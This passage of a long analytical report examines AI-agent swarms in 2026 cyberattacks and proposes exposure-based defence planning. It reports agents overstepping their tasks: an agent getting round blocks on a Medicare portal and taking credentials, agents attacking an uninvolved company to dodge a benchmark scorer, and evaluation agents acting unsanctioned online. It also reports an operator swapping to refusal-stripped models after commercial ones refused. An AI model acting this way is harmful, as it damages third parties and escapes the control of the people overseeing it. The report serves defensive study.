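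The agents compromised at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers were in education, which GreyNoise attributes to PaperCut's customer base. But these break-ins varied greatly in depth:

| Stage reached | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker compromised the server | 440 | 100% |
| Attacker collected credentials | 280 | 64% |
| Attacker obtained deeper system or network secrets | 147 | 33% |
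| Attacker gained full control of the organisation's network | 12 | 3% |

The last stage required the attacker to take an interest in a particular victim. In several cases the takeover came days after the break-in, a delay GreyNoise attributes entirely to the attacker's inaction. At least some of the remaining victims may therefore have escaped because the attacker did not get to them.

The attacker also had a list from earlier campaigns of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia, China and Brazil. The agents still hit 20 servers in eight of those countries, including nine servers in South Africa. GreyNoise has no explanation.

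### Online shops

The clearest record of agents choosing their own next steps comes from Cairn, an open-source program for solving problems with AI. A user gives Cairn a starting point and a goal. Its agents then investigate and post each fact they discover on a board that all agents on the project can read. People can add hints to the board. Security testers use Cairn on systems whose owners have hired them, but criminals use it too, and many leave its control panel open to the internet.

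Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found more than 20 open panels that probably belonged to criminals (*Inside Cairn*, 2026). Fourteen of them formed one Chinese-language cluster with over 1,100 attack projects, mostly against organisations in the United States, Japan and Australia. The attackers apparently wanted lasting access to shops' payment systems so that they could make money from it later.

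An automated process seems to have chosen the shops. According to a typical assignment given to the agents, the sites were real shops in four countries with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million, and an automated browser had checked that they accepted orders. The attacker had thus set criteria for worthwhile victims without having to look at each shop. The agents then probed each site for weaknesses and tried to break in, often without human help.

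*Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the attacks began on 25 September and that the agents had tried more than 1,200 websites by mid-October. They got into sites belonging to over 100 companies, roughly one in twelve. *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that each successful break-in took about 23 hours and cost about $50 in tokens. It is unclear whether the $50 includes a share of the cost of failed attempts. If it does, the attacker spent about $4 on each site tried.

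Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) attributes the spree to a single hacker who did almost none of the work. Reporters read the panels and identified the victims, including the tractor maker Deere, the engine maker Cummins and the appliance company SharkNinja. They could not determine how much data the hacker took. Deere had no indication that the hacker had reached sensitive information, SharkNinja said the site in question held none, and Cummins was investigating a site run by an outside supplier. A different Cairn user stole credit card details.

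### Japan and Taiwan

In the autumn of 2026, many Japanese organisations disclosed that intruders had taken data from their web systems. Investigators found ARTEX, an AI program for security testing, on servers that attackers had used against Japanese companies, and eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) reports that eight firms disclosed breaches. TrendAI, Trend Micro's business-security division, then examined three other sets of servers that attackers had left exposed, and AI had a different role in each.

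On the first set, an open-source tool called CyberStrikeAI divided the work among 44 agents, covering reconnaissance, checks for weaknesses, break-in, theft and a final report. In a short period in October, the agents tested at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. Each organisation received a report in the same format, which suggests that the platform ran the process with little human improvisation. The Hacker News does not say how many break-ins succeeded or how the attacker chose the organisations.

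In the second case, a person planned and led the attack, using a language model to speed up planning and tool writing. The intruder entered a mapping server that still had its factory password and took land records, email data and other data. The third attacker, an experienced operator who ran at least six campaigns between January and October, apparently used AI only to write tools.

TrendAI's researchers say AI has enlarged the attackers' workforce, but "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026), the Japanese edition of the analysis, likewise describes attackers getting in through old systems open to the internet and poor settings.

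*BOSSAI*, by the security company Acronis, describes a system of the same name that worked badly. One operator in Taiwan had connected 12 agents with partly overlapping roles. Some maintained the equipment, while others looked for weaknesses and attacked. They targeted hundreds of organisations in eleven countries, including banks, universities, gambling sites and emergency services. Acronis could find no principle behind the selection beyond reaching as many organisations as possible. It confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, with the loss of medical and personal data, but these were a small share of the organisations targeted.

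Commercial models had helped to build the system but refused to look for weaknesses or carry out attacks, and several asked for proof that the work was legal. The operator switched to models that run on private hardware and have been modified not to refuse. These were weaker, made many mistakes and produced more output than one person could read. The operator had also told the agents not to ask him questions, so they decided for themselves to skip a Honduran military base, which they judged to be outside their assignment.

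### Chosen targets

The campaigns above mostly targeted anyone who fitted a description, whereas groups that work for governments, or at least in their interest, usually want something from a particular organisation. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) finds that such groups used AI in more stages of their intrusions between January and June. In one case, according to TrendAI (2026), an agent did its own reconnaissance inside a target's network and moved from machine to machine.

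TrendAI has also described two groups, one Spanish-speaking and one Portuguese-speaking, that used agents against government and financial organisations. Both groups first opened a channel into the victim's network for the agents to work through. The agents wrote new tools as they needed them, so security products that recognise known tools were less likely to detect them. The agents' reconnaissance started inside the network, so an outside decoy such as GreyNoise's would not have recorded it.

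### How long defenders had

The attack left the PaperCut victims little time to react. The attacker went from an empty workspace to the first real break-in in just under four hours, and took over a network two hours later. Once the full campaign had begun, the agents broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. At one American high school, the attacker went from first access to complete control in seven minutes. Takeovers at the 12 organisations that lost control of their networks took between five and 144 minutes once the attacker began them.

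The shops had about 23 hours to respond. If the imaginary statistics office reviews its security alerts once a day and an attack triggers an alert as soon as it starts, the chance that a review falls within a 23-hour attack is 96 per cent. The chance is 10 per cent for a takeover of 144 minutes and half a per cent for one of seven minutes. An ordinary office therefore has a fair chance of responding to a slow swarm in time, provided that somebody recognises the alert for what it is, but only automatic measures can act in time against a fast one. A Cloudflare web firewall stopped at least one of the PaperCut attempts.

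Defenders had more time before and after these moments. The PaperCut servers were already in a scanning service's records when the attacker went looking for them, and the FortiGate owners could have closed their login pages or changed their passwords at any time before the campaign. Defenders have less time when a flaw is newly published. TrendAI reports that a group aligned with Iran began scanning for one such flaw within days of its disclosure, but does not say that the group needed agents to do so. The attacker was slow to follow up the PaperCut break-ins, and GreyNoise and its partners used that time to warn victims, working around the clock.

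Agents have shortened the time between learning of a weakness and using it against hundreds of organisations. Scanners such as ZMap had already made it quick to find exposed machines, but preparing a working attack and then dealing with each victim individually used to take longer.

### Agents, attempts and victims

The number of agents in a campaign is a poor predictor of how many organisations it reached:

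| Campaign in 2026 | Agents | Targets tried | Known break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate, January–February | A person using AI-written plans and tools | No count | Over 600 devices |
| PaperCut, 31 August | Hundreds | No count | At least 440 servers |
| Cairn spree, from 25 September | No count | Over 1,200 sites | Over 100 companies |
| CyberStrikeAI, October | 44 | At least 19 organisations | No count |
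| BOSSAI | 12 | Hundreds of organisations | Some universities and emergency services |

CyberStrikeAI's 44 agents each handled a different part of the job, as did BOSSAI's 12. The hundreds of agents in the PaperCut campaign were probably copies doing similar work on different victims. Adding agents directly adds victims only when the agents are copies of this kind, but an attacker with enough money can also run the same 12 roles against ten organisations or ten thousand.

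The Cairn spree is the only case with figures for both attempts and successes. One in twelve attempts succeeded, but the attacker had already screened the shops for traffic and a working checkout, and a break-in could mean no more than access to a minor site. For the FortiGate and PaperCut campaigns, nobody outside knows what share of targets the attacker broke into. Acronis considers the failure rate of agents severely under-reported. Its own account supports this, as does the attacker's record of failures that AWS found.

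Most of these accounts come from security companies, which sell protection against the attacks they describe and so have a reason to publish the cases in which agents did well. The better evidence is what others have checked, such as the victims Reuters identified or the breaches Japanese firms disclosed. Those firms confirmed the damage, but the evidence for AI's role in it still comes from what investigators found on the attackers' servers.

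The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that JPCERT/CC, Japan's national centre for coordinating responses to computer attacks, has found about 1,000 suspected attack servers online since October and is tracking 600 to 700 of them. Most hosted tools such as ARTEX, and the servers appeared to be searching for weaknesses and trying to steal configuration files. JPCERT/CC has no product to sell, although security firms helped with its investigation. Its findings are good evidence that the practice has spread well beyond a few famous cases. There may be far fewer attackers than servers, because a single cluster ran 14 of the Cairn panels, and at that ratio 1,000 servers would belong to about 70 operators. Some of the servers may also belong to legitimate testers, many of whom had left Cairn panels open too.

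The published cases may also be biased in the opposite direction, understating what agents can do for attackers. AWS, TrendAI, Acronis and Fagerland all learned as much as they did because the attackers had left their own servers unprotected. Fagerland saw no obvious activity by state-sponsored groups on the open panels, and remarks that such groups presumably know how to secure theirs. The public record therefore contains hardly any detail about competent attackers, who may use agents more effectively.

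### Findings left in public

An attacker looking for victims could have read the notes that OpenAI's agents left on public wikis, or the link scanner's records of the agents' requests. None of the reports on the campaigns above mentions an attacker who did, so they contain no evidence that task-driven probing has helped a criminal.

That does not show that it has not happened. Investigators usually reconstruct a campaign from the attacker's tools and target lists, and a person who copied a password from a wiki might leave no trace of where it came from. But most of the notes were links and public statistics, which would have been of little use to a thief. The exceptions are access keys, such as the one that agents wrote into a public log at Vanderbilt University.

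Attackers look for exposed keys. Between 28 July and 23 August 2026, GreyNoise recorded scanners at 824 network addresses that falsely identified as the web crawlers of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies while requesting files that hold passwords and keys. None of the addresses was on the companies' published lists, so this was ordinary scanning disguised as AI crawling. GreyNoise saw only the requests and cannot tell whether any website returned a file. If an agent had left a key in such a place, these scanners could have reached it.

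Attackers also use reconnaissance that other people did for other reasons. The PaperCut attacker took the list of servers from a scanning service, so the agents did not have to search for them. Hostile agents' own findings may be the richest source of this kind. The open Cairn panels showed anyone who came across them the names of victims, the weaknesses the agents had found, and working passwords. Fagerland withheld the addresses until somebody could take the panels down, because a second attacker could have collected everything the first attacker's agents had found.

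## Which assumptions about attackers fail, and which survive

The kill chain, ATT&CK and NIST's ratings were mostly written with human attackers in mind. Defenders who plan with these models tend to make six assumptions, though none of the models requires all six. The table compares how well each assumption holds for the two kinds of probing.

| Assumption | Task-driven probing | Hostile reconnaissance |
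|---|---|---|
| The source means harm | Fails | True by definition, but the requests may not show it |
| It chose this organisation | Fails in the sense that matters: the agent came for a fact | Holds for spies, often fails for criminals |
| Its skill shows how dangerous it is | Fails | Weak guide |
| Its steps come in a fixed order | Fails | Holds loosely |
| Costs and penalties deter it | Mostly fails for the agent, may hold for its developer | Mostly holds for the person in charge |
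| Related traffic has one controller | Often fails | Usually holds, but is harder to establish |

### Intent and choice of target

Even after an incident, people can disagree about whether it was an attack. Australia's prime minister said the agent on the Medicare statistics portal got round blocks that had repeatedly refused its requests. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that archived copies of the portal's own code pointed to an address that required no login. The agent may therefore have used an address the site itself supplied. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the reporter it was unclear whether this was a hack "in the normal sense of the term".

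A misconfigured address would explain only how the agent got in. OpenAI itself says the model then ran commands and retrieved credentials, which the misconfiguration didn't require it to do. But neither version of events involves a wish to harm Medicare.

Task-driven agents do select the sites they visit, but not as victims. Whoever wrote the benchmark question about school counsellors specified the US Department of Education's civil-rights data, and so chose the site before any agent saw the question. A defender who asks "who would want to attack us?" will not think of someone writing a benchmark question.

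Spies still choose their targets. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, probably working for China, used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* includes target selection in the first phase of the operation. Most of the criminal campaigns of 2026 began instead with a list or a set of criteria. According to Jones (2026), in *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI*, both state-linked and criminal groups now use agentic tools to find new victims.

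An agent may also choose what to examine within an organisation its operator has picked. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used commercial AI to break into 11 Mexican government organisations and a water utility. *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, by the industrial security company Dragos, reports that the AI identified the utility's neighbouring industrial control systems without being asked about such equipment. An agent may therefore look at other systems even when the defender knows what the attacker wants.

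### Skill as a measure of danger

Anthropic has tested whether skilled attackers are the dangerous ones. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity. They selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, summarised what each had done, and matched the actions to techniques in ATT&CK. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 distinct techniques, covering all 14 tactics in the version they used. (The current total of 15 reflects MITRE's decision in April 2026 to split one tactic in two.)

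They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points were for the threat, which includes clear intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more were for how far the model could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. Claude graded each account's skill from its prompts and tool use.

Skill was a weak guide to risk among these accounts. Guru and colleagues removed the skill grade from the total risk score, so as not to compare it with itself, and found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. The correlation between the number of techniques an account used and its risk score was 0.27. Squaring these correlations shows that skill alone could account for about 8 per cent of the variation in scores, and the number of techniques for about 7 per cent.

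GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. According to Guru and colleagues, GTG-1002 stood out because of the software around the model, which let it carry out one stage after another while people gave only general direction. The type of technique was also more informative than the number. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between machines inside a network averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

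The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Guru and colleagues explain that the score measures how concerning a case of misuse is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The low correlations therefore show that skill is a poor guide to Anthropic's level of concern, which may differ from the damage done. The sample also contains only people Anthropic caught. If either obvious skill or obvious harm was enough to get an account banned, accounts with neither would be missing, which alone would weaken the correlation between the two. Skilled attackers may also hide their activity better, which would lower their impact scores.

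Guru and colleagues also report that removing the skill grade leaves the ranking of accounts almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because skill is only one part of a component worth 35 points, so removing it could not have changed the ranking very much.

Evidence from outside Anthropic supports the same conclusion. The attacker who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls failed repeatedly against patched software. In task-driven probing, skill is an even weaker predictor of the outcome, because an agent running on the most capable model available may do nothing worse than read a table, and the outcome depends largely on whether the site gives it access.

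### Order and deterrence

In the kill chain, an attacker installs a program on the victim's machine and controls it from outside before taking anything. A task-driven agent needs neither step. It starts by asking for what it wants. If that fails, it may test for a weakness, and may then go back to reading public pages. Defences that rely on detecting the installed program or the outside connection may therefore miss the agent's activity entirely.

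Hostile campaigns follow more of the kill chain's order. GTG-1002's agents wrote a summary of the data they had collected, and a person approved it before the data left the victim's network. But the PaperCut attacker began developing the attack before the list of victims was ready, which breaks the order of the kill chain's first two phases. This fits ATT&CK more easily, because attackers can skip columns of the matrix and loop back. Rees warns students in the study guide *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* that it is not a strict timeline. Hutchins and colleagues' main argument also survives, because an attacker who needs several things to go right still fails if one of them goes wrong. A web firewall stopped at least one of the PaperCut attempts, regardless of the order in which the attacker had prepared.

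Deterrence still works on many attackers. The FortiGate attacker usually moved on when a victim proved difficult, as NIST's model predicts. Fear of the authorities may explain why the PaperCut attacker had a list of countries to avoid, but the agents did not always follow it.

A refusal uses up a little of a task-driven agent's budget and gives it an error message to read. Some agents do respond to an expected penalty. The agents in the Hugging Face incident expected the scorer to reject their shortcut, so they attacked another company instead. NIST would call this threat shifting, and it moved the harm to an organisation that had nothing to do with the test. A few agents hold back for other reasons. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes one that decided not to take part because it judged another agent's uploads to be malicious.

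Legal penalties can affect an agent only through the people who train and run it. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack and joined 14 colleagues in writing to the company. Such pressure may change how a developer trains its next model, but it comes too late to influence an agent already at work.

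### One cause or one controller

The emails sent to Lockheed Martin in 2009 shared a network address and a hidden program. This was good evidence of a single sender, because unrelated senders were unlikely to share both.

Agents run by unrelated people often produce similar traffic. Any developer can run DeepSearchQA, the public benchmark that includes the question about school counsellors, and each run may send agents to the same government site to try the same code numbers. The benchmark prompts all of this traffic, but no one directs the agents as a group. Whoever built the imaginary statistics office's detector might reasonably call them a swarm, but blocking one company's agents would not stop another's.

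Even when one company runs all the agents, it may not be directing them. Wijk and colleagues found that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paid for the agents and their goals came from a benchmark, but the agents organised their own coordination.

A hostile swarm usually has somebody in charge, but similar traffic in two attacks is now weaker evidence that the same person ran both. Two criminals who have never met can run Cairn, the program behind the attacks on online shops, with the same model and send much the same requests. A defender who matches the traffic pattern may have identified the software rather than the attacker.

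### Swarms as a hazard with a rate

A town that plans for floods estimates how often they come and how high the water rises, and has no need to consider motives. A defender could treat swarms in the same way, as a hazard with a rate. Suppose that each probe has a chance $q$ of finding a weakness. If the probes are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ probes finds a weakness is

$$P_n = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

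With $q = 0.0001$, or one in 10,000, the probability of finding something is about 1 per cent after a hundred probes and about 63 per cent after ten thousand. A visitor who is harmless on any one occasion becomes a serious risk through repetition, even if nobody intends it.

The formula has only two inputs, but $q$ is hard to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has some of the little data available. In July 2026, some of the agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes the institute's count of 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 evaluation attempts, all of them unsuccessful. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the tests gave agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. Ordinary agents therefore probably overstep less often.

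No successes in 19 instances is consistent with $q = 0$, but if the instances were independent, it is also consistent with any $q$ up to about 15 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The value of $q$ also depends on what counts as a probe. The attacks on online shops succeeded at about one site in twelve, but each successful break-in took about 23 hours, so the chance of success for a single request would be far smaller.

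### Why ten thousand probes are not ten thousand chances

The larger problem is that the agents are not independent. Agents built on the same model have similar knowledge and tend to try similar things, so if their usual ideas do not work on a site, sending more of them will not help much.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, work out the mathematics for a model that attempts the same problem many times. Applied to probing, it gives each site its own chance $\theta$ that a probe by this kind of agent succeeds. For some sites $\theta$ is zero. The chance that $n$ probes find something at a randomly chosen site is then

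$$P_n = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\theta)^n\right] \le 1 - (1-q)^n$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all sites and $q$ is the average value of $\theta$. The simple formula is thus "an upper bound, not a prediction", and it is exact for many probes only if every site has the same $\theta$.

The gap can be very large. In each column below, the first probe at a random site has the same chance of success, one in 10,000. In the middle column, one site in 100 has a weakness that each probe finds with probability 0.01, and the other 99 have none that the agents can find. In the last column, difficulty varies smoothly, with a great many very hard sites and a few easier ones. (It uses one of the distributions that Bay and Yearick consider, a beta distribution with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 999.9$.)

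| Probes per site | All sites alike | One site in 100 is vulnerable | Difficulty varies smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | 21% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 1% | 50% |

If only one site in 100 is vulnerable, 10,000 probes per site succeed at 1 per cent of sites instead of 63 per cent. But at a vulnerable site, the chance of a success reaches 63 per cent after only 100 probes. The average therefore understates the risk to vulnerable sites and overstates it for the rest, and an owner usually doesn't know which kind of site they have.

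The last column shows the pattern that researchers often see when models attempt a set of problems many times. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the chance of failure on any single solvable problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, while a concentration of very hard problems makes the overall success rate improve much more slowly. Bay and Yearick likewise found that repeated attempts at the same problem were close to independent, and that the shortfall came from differences between problems. This suggests that what probing agents have in common matters mainly because it determines which sites they can get into at all.

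Switching to another company's model helps an attacker less than it would if models made mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models make many of the same mistakes, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. The effect also appears in security work. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 265 real code changes, each of which had introduced a known flaw. The best of the eight models found 78.1 per cent of the flaws. All eight together found 91.3 per cent, leaving 23 undetected. If the models had missed flaws independently, at the rates in the study, the expected number missed by all eight would have been about 0.05.

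Yang and colleagues' agents could read the source code, which an outsider probing a website usually cannot, so the exact numbers will not carry over. The results also suggest that an attacker could find more flaws by using specialised software or a newer model. One of the models, running in software designed for security work, found six of the 22 otherwise unfound flaws that it examined, at about ten times the usual cost. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. Withstanding 10,000 probes by one model is good evidence that a site will withstand the next probe by that model, but much weaker evidence that it will withstand a probe by the model's successor.

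Agents can also waste effort even when they can share what they learn. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which four agents shared notes while improving a piece of software. Two of them independently built the same feature, noticed the overlap, and then did it again with another feature, all within 13 minutes. The paper attributes this to notes that show what other agents have finished but do not reliably show what they are about to try.

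Using many agents can still help an attacker. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that teams scored higher than single agents on a task based on a real vulnerability, which the software's maker had patched in 2024. Tests of one agent at a time may therefore understate what a group can do. When agents are able to exploit a weakness, they can also do so at every other site with the same software. The PaperCut campaign broke into at least 440 servers for this reason. The similarity of agents makes the hazard to a single organisation smaller than the simple formula suggests, but it also means that a government or an insurer may face many losses on the same day.

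### Whether swarms need a new adversary model

One argument against a new model of attackers is that the attacks so far have been ordinary. Research published around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 found that AI had made attacks faster and larger without replacing familiar methods, according to THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026). Cable and colleagues call the attempts on the American and Canadian government sites rudimentary, and both apparently failed. Even in the Mexican water case, Dragos' *AI in the Breach* concludes that current AI models give attackers no new abilities against industrial equipment, though they help intruders already in the office network notice it.

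ATT&CK can also describe these attacks. All 13,873 of Anthropic's observations fitted existing categories. MITRE's entry on GTG-1002 lists 26 uses of techniques, five of them for reconnaissance. MITRE is also updating the catalogue. *Query Public AI Services* covers attackers who use language models to research possible victims, and the October 2026 version added the Mexican breach.

Guru and colleagues reply that the catalogue lists individual actions but has no category for an agent that links them together and decides what to do next, which they say is what made GTG-1002 dangerous. They wrote this in June about an older version of the catalogue, and said they were discussing it with MITRE. Such a category would help investigators compare campaigns. It would help victims less, because they receive the same requests whether a person or an agent decides to send them, although an agent's requests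 arrive faster.

So far, there is a stronger case for keeping the old models than for abandoning them when reconnaissance is hostile. Hostile operators want money, secrets or access, so an organisation that knows what it has that they want can still make a reasonable guess at who will target it.

The old threat models have much more trouble with agents that nobody sent to attack. *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors*, by the AI testing company Irregular, warns that an agent can decide to take offensive action, even against its own owner, without direction from its designers or an attacker. A threat model that starts with who wants to harm the organisation does not account for such an agent.

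The traditional risk formula makes this worse because it multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so a threat of zero makes the whole risk zero. Partly for this reason, Guru and colleagues add their components together instead. They give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a working attack program while experimenting with a coding agent. Multiplication would give a risk of zero because the user had no clear intent. NIST does not prescribe such a formula, but an organisation that ranks threats by intent gets a similar result when it leaves out everyone without a motive.

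This does the most harm to organisations with nothing obvious to steal. Any ranking of targets by attackers' intent would put an archive of century-old divorce records and a dormant German wiki at the bottom, yet agents went to both. At the imaginary statistics office, such a ranking would put next month's inflation figure first and omit the forgotten test server.

Supporters of intent-based ranking can fairly point out that the archive seems to have lost nothing. They are also right that a defender with a limited budget should protect the inflation figure first, as long as the neglected system holds only public data and gives no access to other systems. The Medicare portal published statistics, but an agent took credentials and internal files from it. An assessor who asked only who would want the statistics would have had no reason to look for the credentials.

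Task-driven probing therefore needs to be listed as a separate threat, alongside hostile actors. NIST's "accidental" category fits it poorly because the source is outside the organisation, responds to what it finds, and can change in reach whenever a developer releases a new model. An assessor cannot rate its intent, but can ask what facts would bring agents to a site and what those agents could reach if their first request failed.

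## How defence planning changes

Planners who start from attackers' motives first identify what the organisation would be most harmed by losing and who might target it. The imaginary statistics office would put next month's inflation figure first, and spend most of its budget on the few people and machines that handle the figure before its release. If the office started from exposure instead, it would list everything an outsider can reach and assume that something will read and test each item for reasons the office could not have guessed. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's agency for electronic intelligence and cyber security, expects attackers' capability to depend increasingly on how much computing power and time they have, which is a reason to plan from exposure.

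The forgotten test server, which appears only in the exposure plan, may hold a working password for the office's main database, which would put it on a route to the inflation figure. Kramarz (2026), in *One breach, please, and make no mistakes*, Talos's advice on preparing for swarms, recommends mapping such routes from start to end. His example runs from an outward-facing network switch through a web server, an application, a database and the directory of user accounts to customer data.

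The exposure plan also misses some threats, such as an employee whom a trader has bribed, because it lists only reachable machines. And it gives the office no reason to spend more on protecting the inflation figure than the canteen menu. The office can use exposure to decide what to list, and value to decide how much to spend on each item.

### Removing what nobody needs

Once the office switches off the test server, no request can reveal a weakness in it. Closing exposed login pages would have protected the FortiGate owners in the same way.

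Keeping the list current is the hard part. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises government bodies and large companies to identify all their internet-facing services every day and remove the unnecessary ones. CISA (2026), the US agency responsible for securing civilian government networks, requires federal agencies to confirm their exposed addresses and domain names every quarter and to let it scan them. A daily check would find a new test server about 12 hours after it goes online, on average, while a quarterly check alone would take about 45 days.

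Somebody also has to check whether anything still depends on an old machine. A cautious office blocks outside access for a month, waits for complaints, and only then switches the machine off. Deleting exposed files is not enough, because agents or scanners may already have copied them. If a file contained an access key, the office also has to cancel the key.

### Replies that reveal less

The office could send outsiders a reference number instead of an error message that names its database program, and keep the technical details in a log for its own staff. This takes little work, but it also makes it harder for honest programmers to find their mistakes.

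Carelessly removing detail from error messages could cause more probing. If an agent looking for bakery closures receives only "request failed", it cannot tell whether the district, the year or the code was wrong, so it tries changing all three. A better message gives detailed information about the data without describing the system behind it, for instance that figures for this district begin in 2016.

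Long random record codes make guessing much harder. In the earlier example, 30,000 random guesses at six-digit numbers found about 590 of the office's 20,000 records. Codes of 12 random letters and digits have about $4.7 \times 10^{18}$ possibilities, so the same number of guesses would almost certainly find nothing. The office still needs to check who may see each record, because people share links.

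Outsiders can still combine shorter replies, but rounding can make the result less precise. If the office rounds the two bakery totals from the earlier example, $3.1 million and $1.9 million, to the nearest half million, outsiders can conclude only that the larger bakery's turnover is between $0.5 million and $1.5 million. Honest users also get less precise figures, so the office would want to round only totals made up of a few firms. Tavakkoli and colleagues list smaller replies and deliberate uncertainty as possible complements to detection, but they tested neither.

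### Access and identity

A persistent agent does less damage if its access covers only one task. Someone who registers to study bakery closures could receive a credential that opens only the tables on business closures and expires after an hour. If the agent writes the credential into a public log, a thief who finds it the next day can't use it.

The office's own software needs similar limits. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving the accounts behind internet-facing services as little access as possible, and separating those services from one another and from the internal network. If the Medicare portal's account had been able to read only published tables, the agent's commands there would probably have yielded much less.

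The difficulty with narrow credentials is deciding what access each task requires, because researchers often don't know in advance which tables they need. If narrow credentials are tedious to obtain, staff will start issuing broad ones. A swarm can also apply for thousands of narrow credentials, giving a believable purpose for each.

That makes it useful to know who runs each agent. An operator could sign its agents' requests with a secret digital key, and the office could check the signatures against a matching public key. Unsigned claims of identity are unreliable, since scanners already pose as AI companies' crawlers. With signatures, the office could give each operator a single allowance, however many agents it runs.

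A signature would not make an agent behave well. OpenAI's agents could have carried valid signatures throughout and still probed the same sites. Hostile agents can omit the signature and pose as people using browsers. The scheme therefore restrains hostile agents only if sites give unsigned visitors less access, which would also affect people who have good reason to read public information anonymously.

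### An exposure budget

Suppose the office's 20,000 records are harmless one by one, but a full copy would let someone work out the figures of individual firms. The office allows each identity three requests. If $n$ identities divide the work, they can obtain $3n$ different records, so 6,667 identities are enough to copy everything.

An exposure budget limits the number of distinct records, $B$, that the office releases to all unverified clients together. With both limits in force, a swarm's coverage is at most

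$$C \le \frac{\min(3n,\, B)}{20{,}000}$$

The table shows the result for a budget of 2,000 records a day.

| Unverified identities | Coverage in a day, individual cap only | Coverage in a day, with the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 10% |
| 6,667 | 100% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 10% |

The office does not have to work out which clients belong to the swarm, so the budget works even when no detector could tell the swarm's traffic from that of ordinary visitors.

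This protection also restricts ordinary visitors. Suppose that on a quiet day they make 5,000 requests, 4,000 of them for 500 popular records and the rest spread evenly over the other 19,500. The office reserves 500 places in the budget for the popular records, which leaves 1,500 for the others. Visitors request only about 975 different less popular records that day, so nobody notices the limit.

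Then a swarm arrives first thing in the morning. At 261 requests a second, the rate the test service managed in the SwarmReconGuard experiments, it uses up the 1,500 places in six seconds. For the rest of the day, the office can give unverified visitors only records it has already released. A visitor who wants a less popular record has a one-in-13 chance of getting it. About 920 ordinary requests fail, or 18 per cent of the day's total. Someone who only wanted to annoy the office could do the same.

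A daily budget also resets each morning. A patient swarm can collect 1,500 new records every day and have the whole database in 13 days, compared with 77 seconds with only the individual cap. If the office never reset the budget, the loss would stay at 10 per cent, but ordinary visitors would exhaust the budget during the second day. The daily budget mainly delays the loss, though it also gives a clear warning if it runs out within seconds of opening.

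The office can reduce the harm to real users by asking clients for verification once the budget runs out, instead of refusing them. If each verified client may then see 200 further records a day, a swarm that has used up the budget needs 90 verified identities to collect the remaining 18,000 records that day, which is a real but modest obstacle for a criminal. Tavakkoli and colleagues suggest budgets for a whole service but have not tried one. The traffic figures here are invented, so an office would have to measure its own traffic before choosing a limit.

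### Open data that agents can fetch

A full copy of statistics that are already public does no harm, so a budget for them makes no sense. The office could put each table in a single file, explain its codes in a plain catalogue and state which figures do not exist. Each agent that searched the US Department of Education's site for figures on school counsellors could have found them in one download if the file had been well labelled.

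The evidence that publishing downloadable tables would prevent probing is indirect. At three of the sites that Transluce examined, agents turned to hacking only after ordinary requests had failed, so easier access might have kept them from trying. Publishing the tables would not stop a hostile agent, or one looking for a figure that the office does not publish. The office must also keep the files up to date and pay for the downloads, but it can check a fixed set of tables for revealing combinations before publication, which is impractical for every query that an outsider might send.

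The files should sit on a server that holds nothing else. An agent that breaks in there finds only what it could have downloaded.

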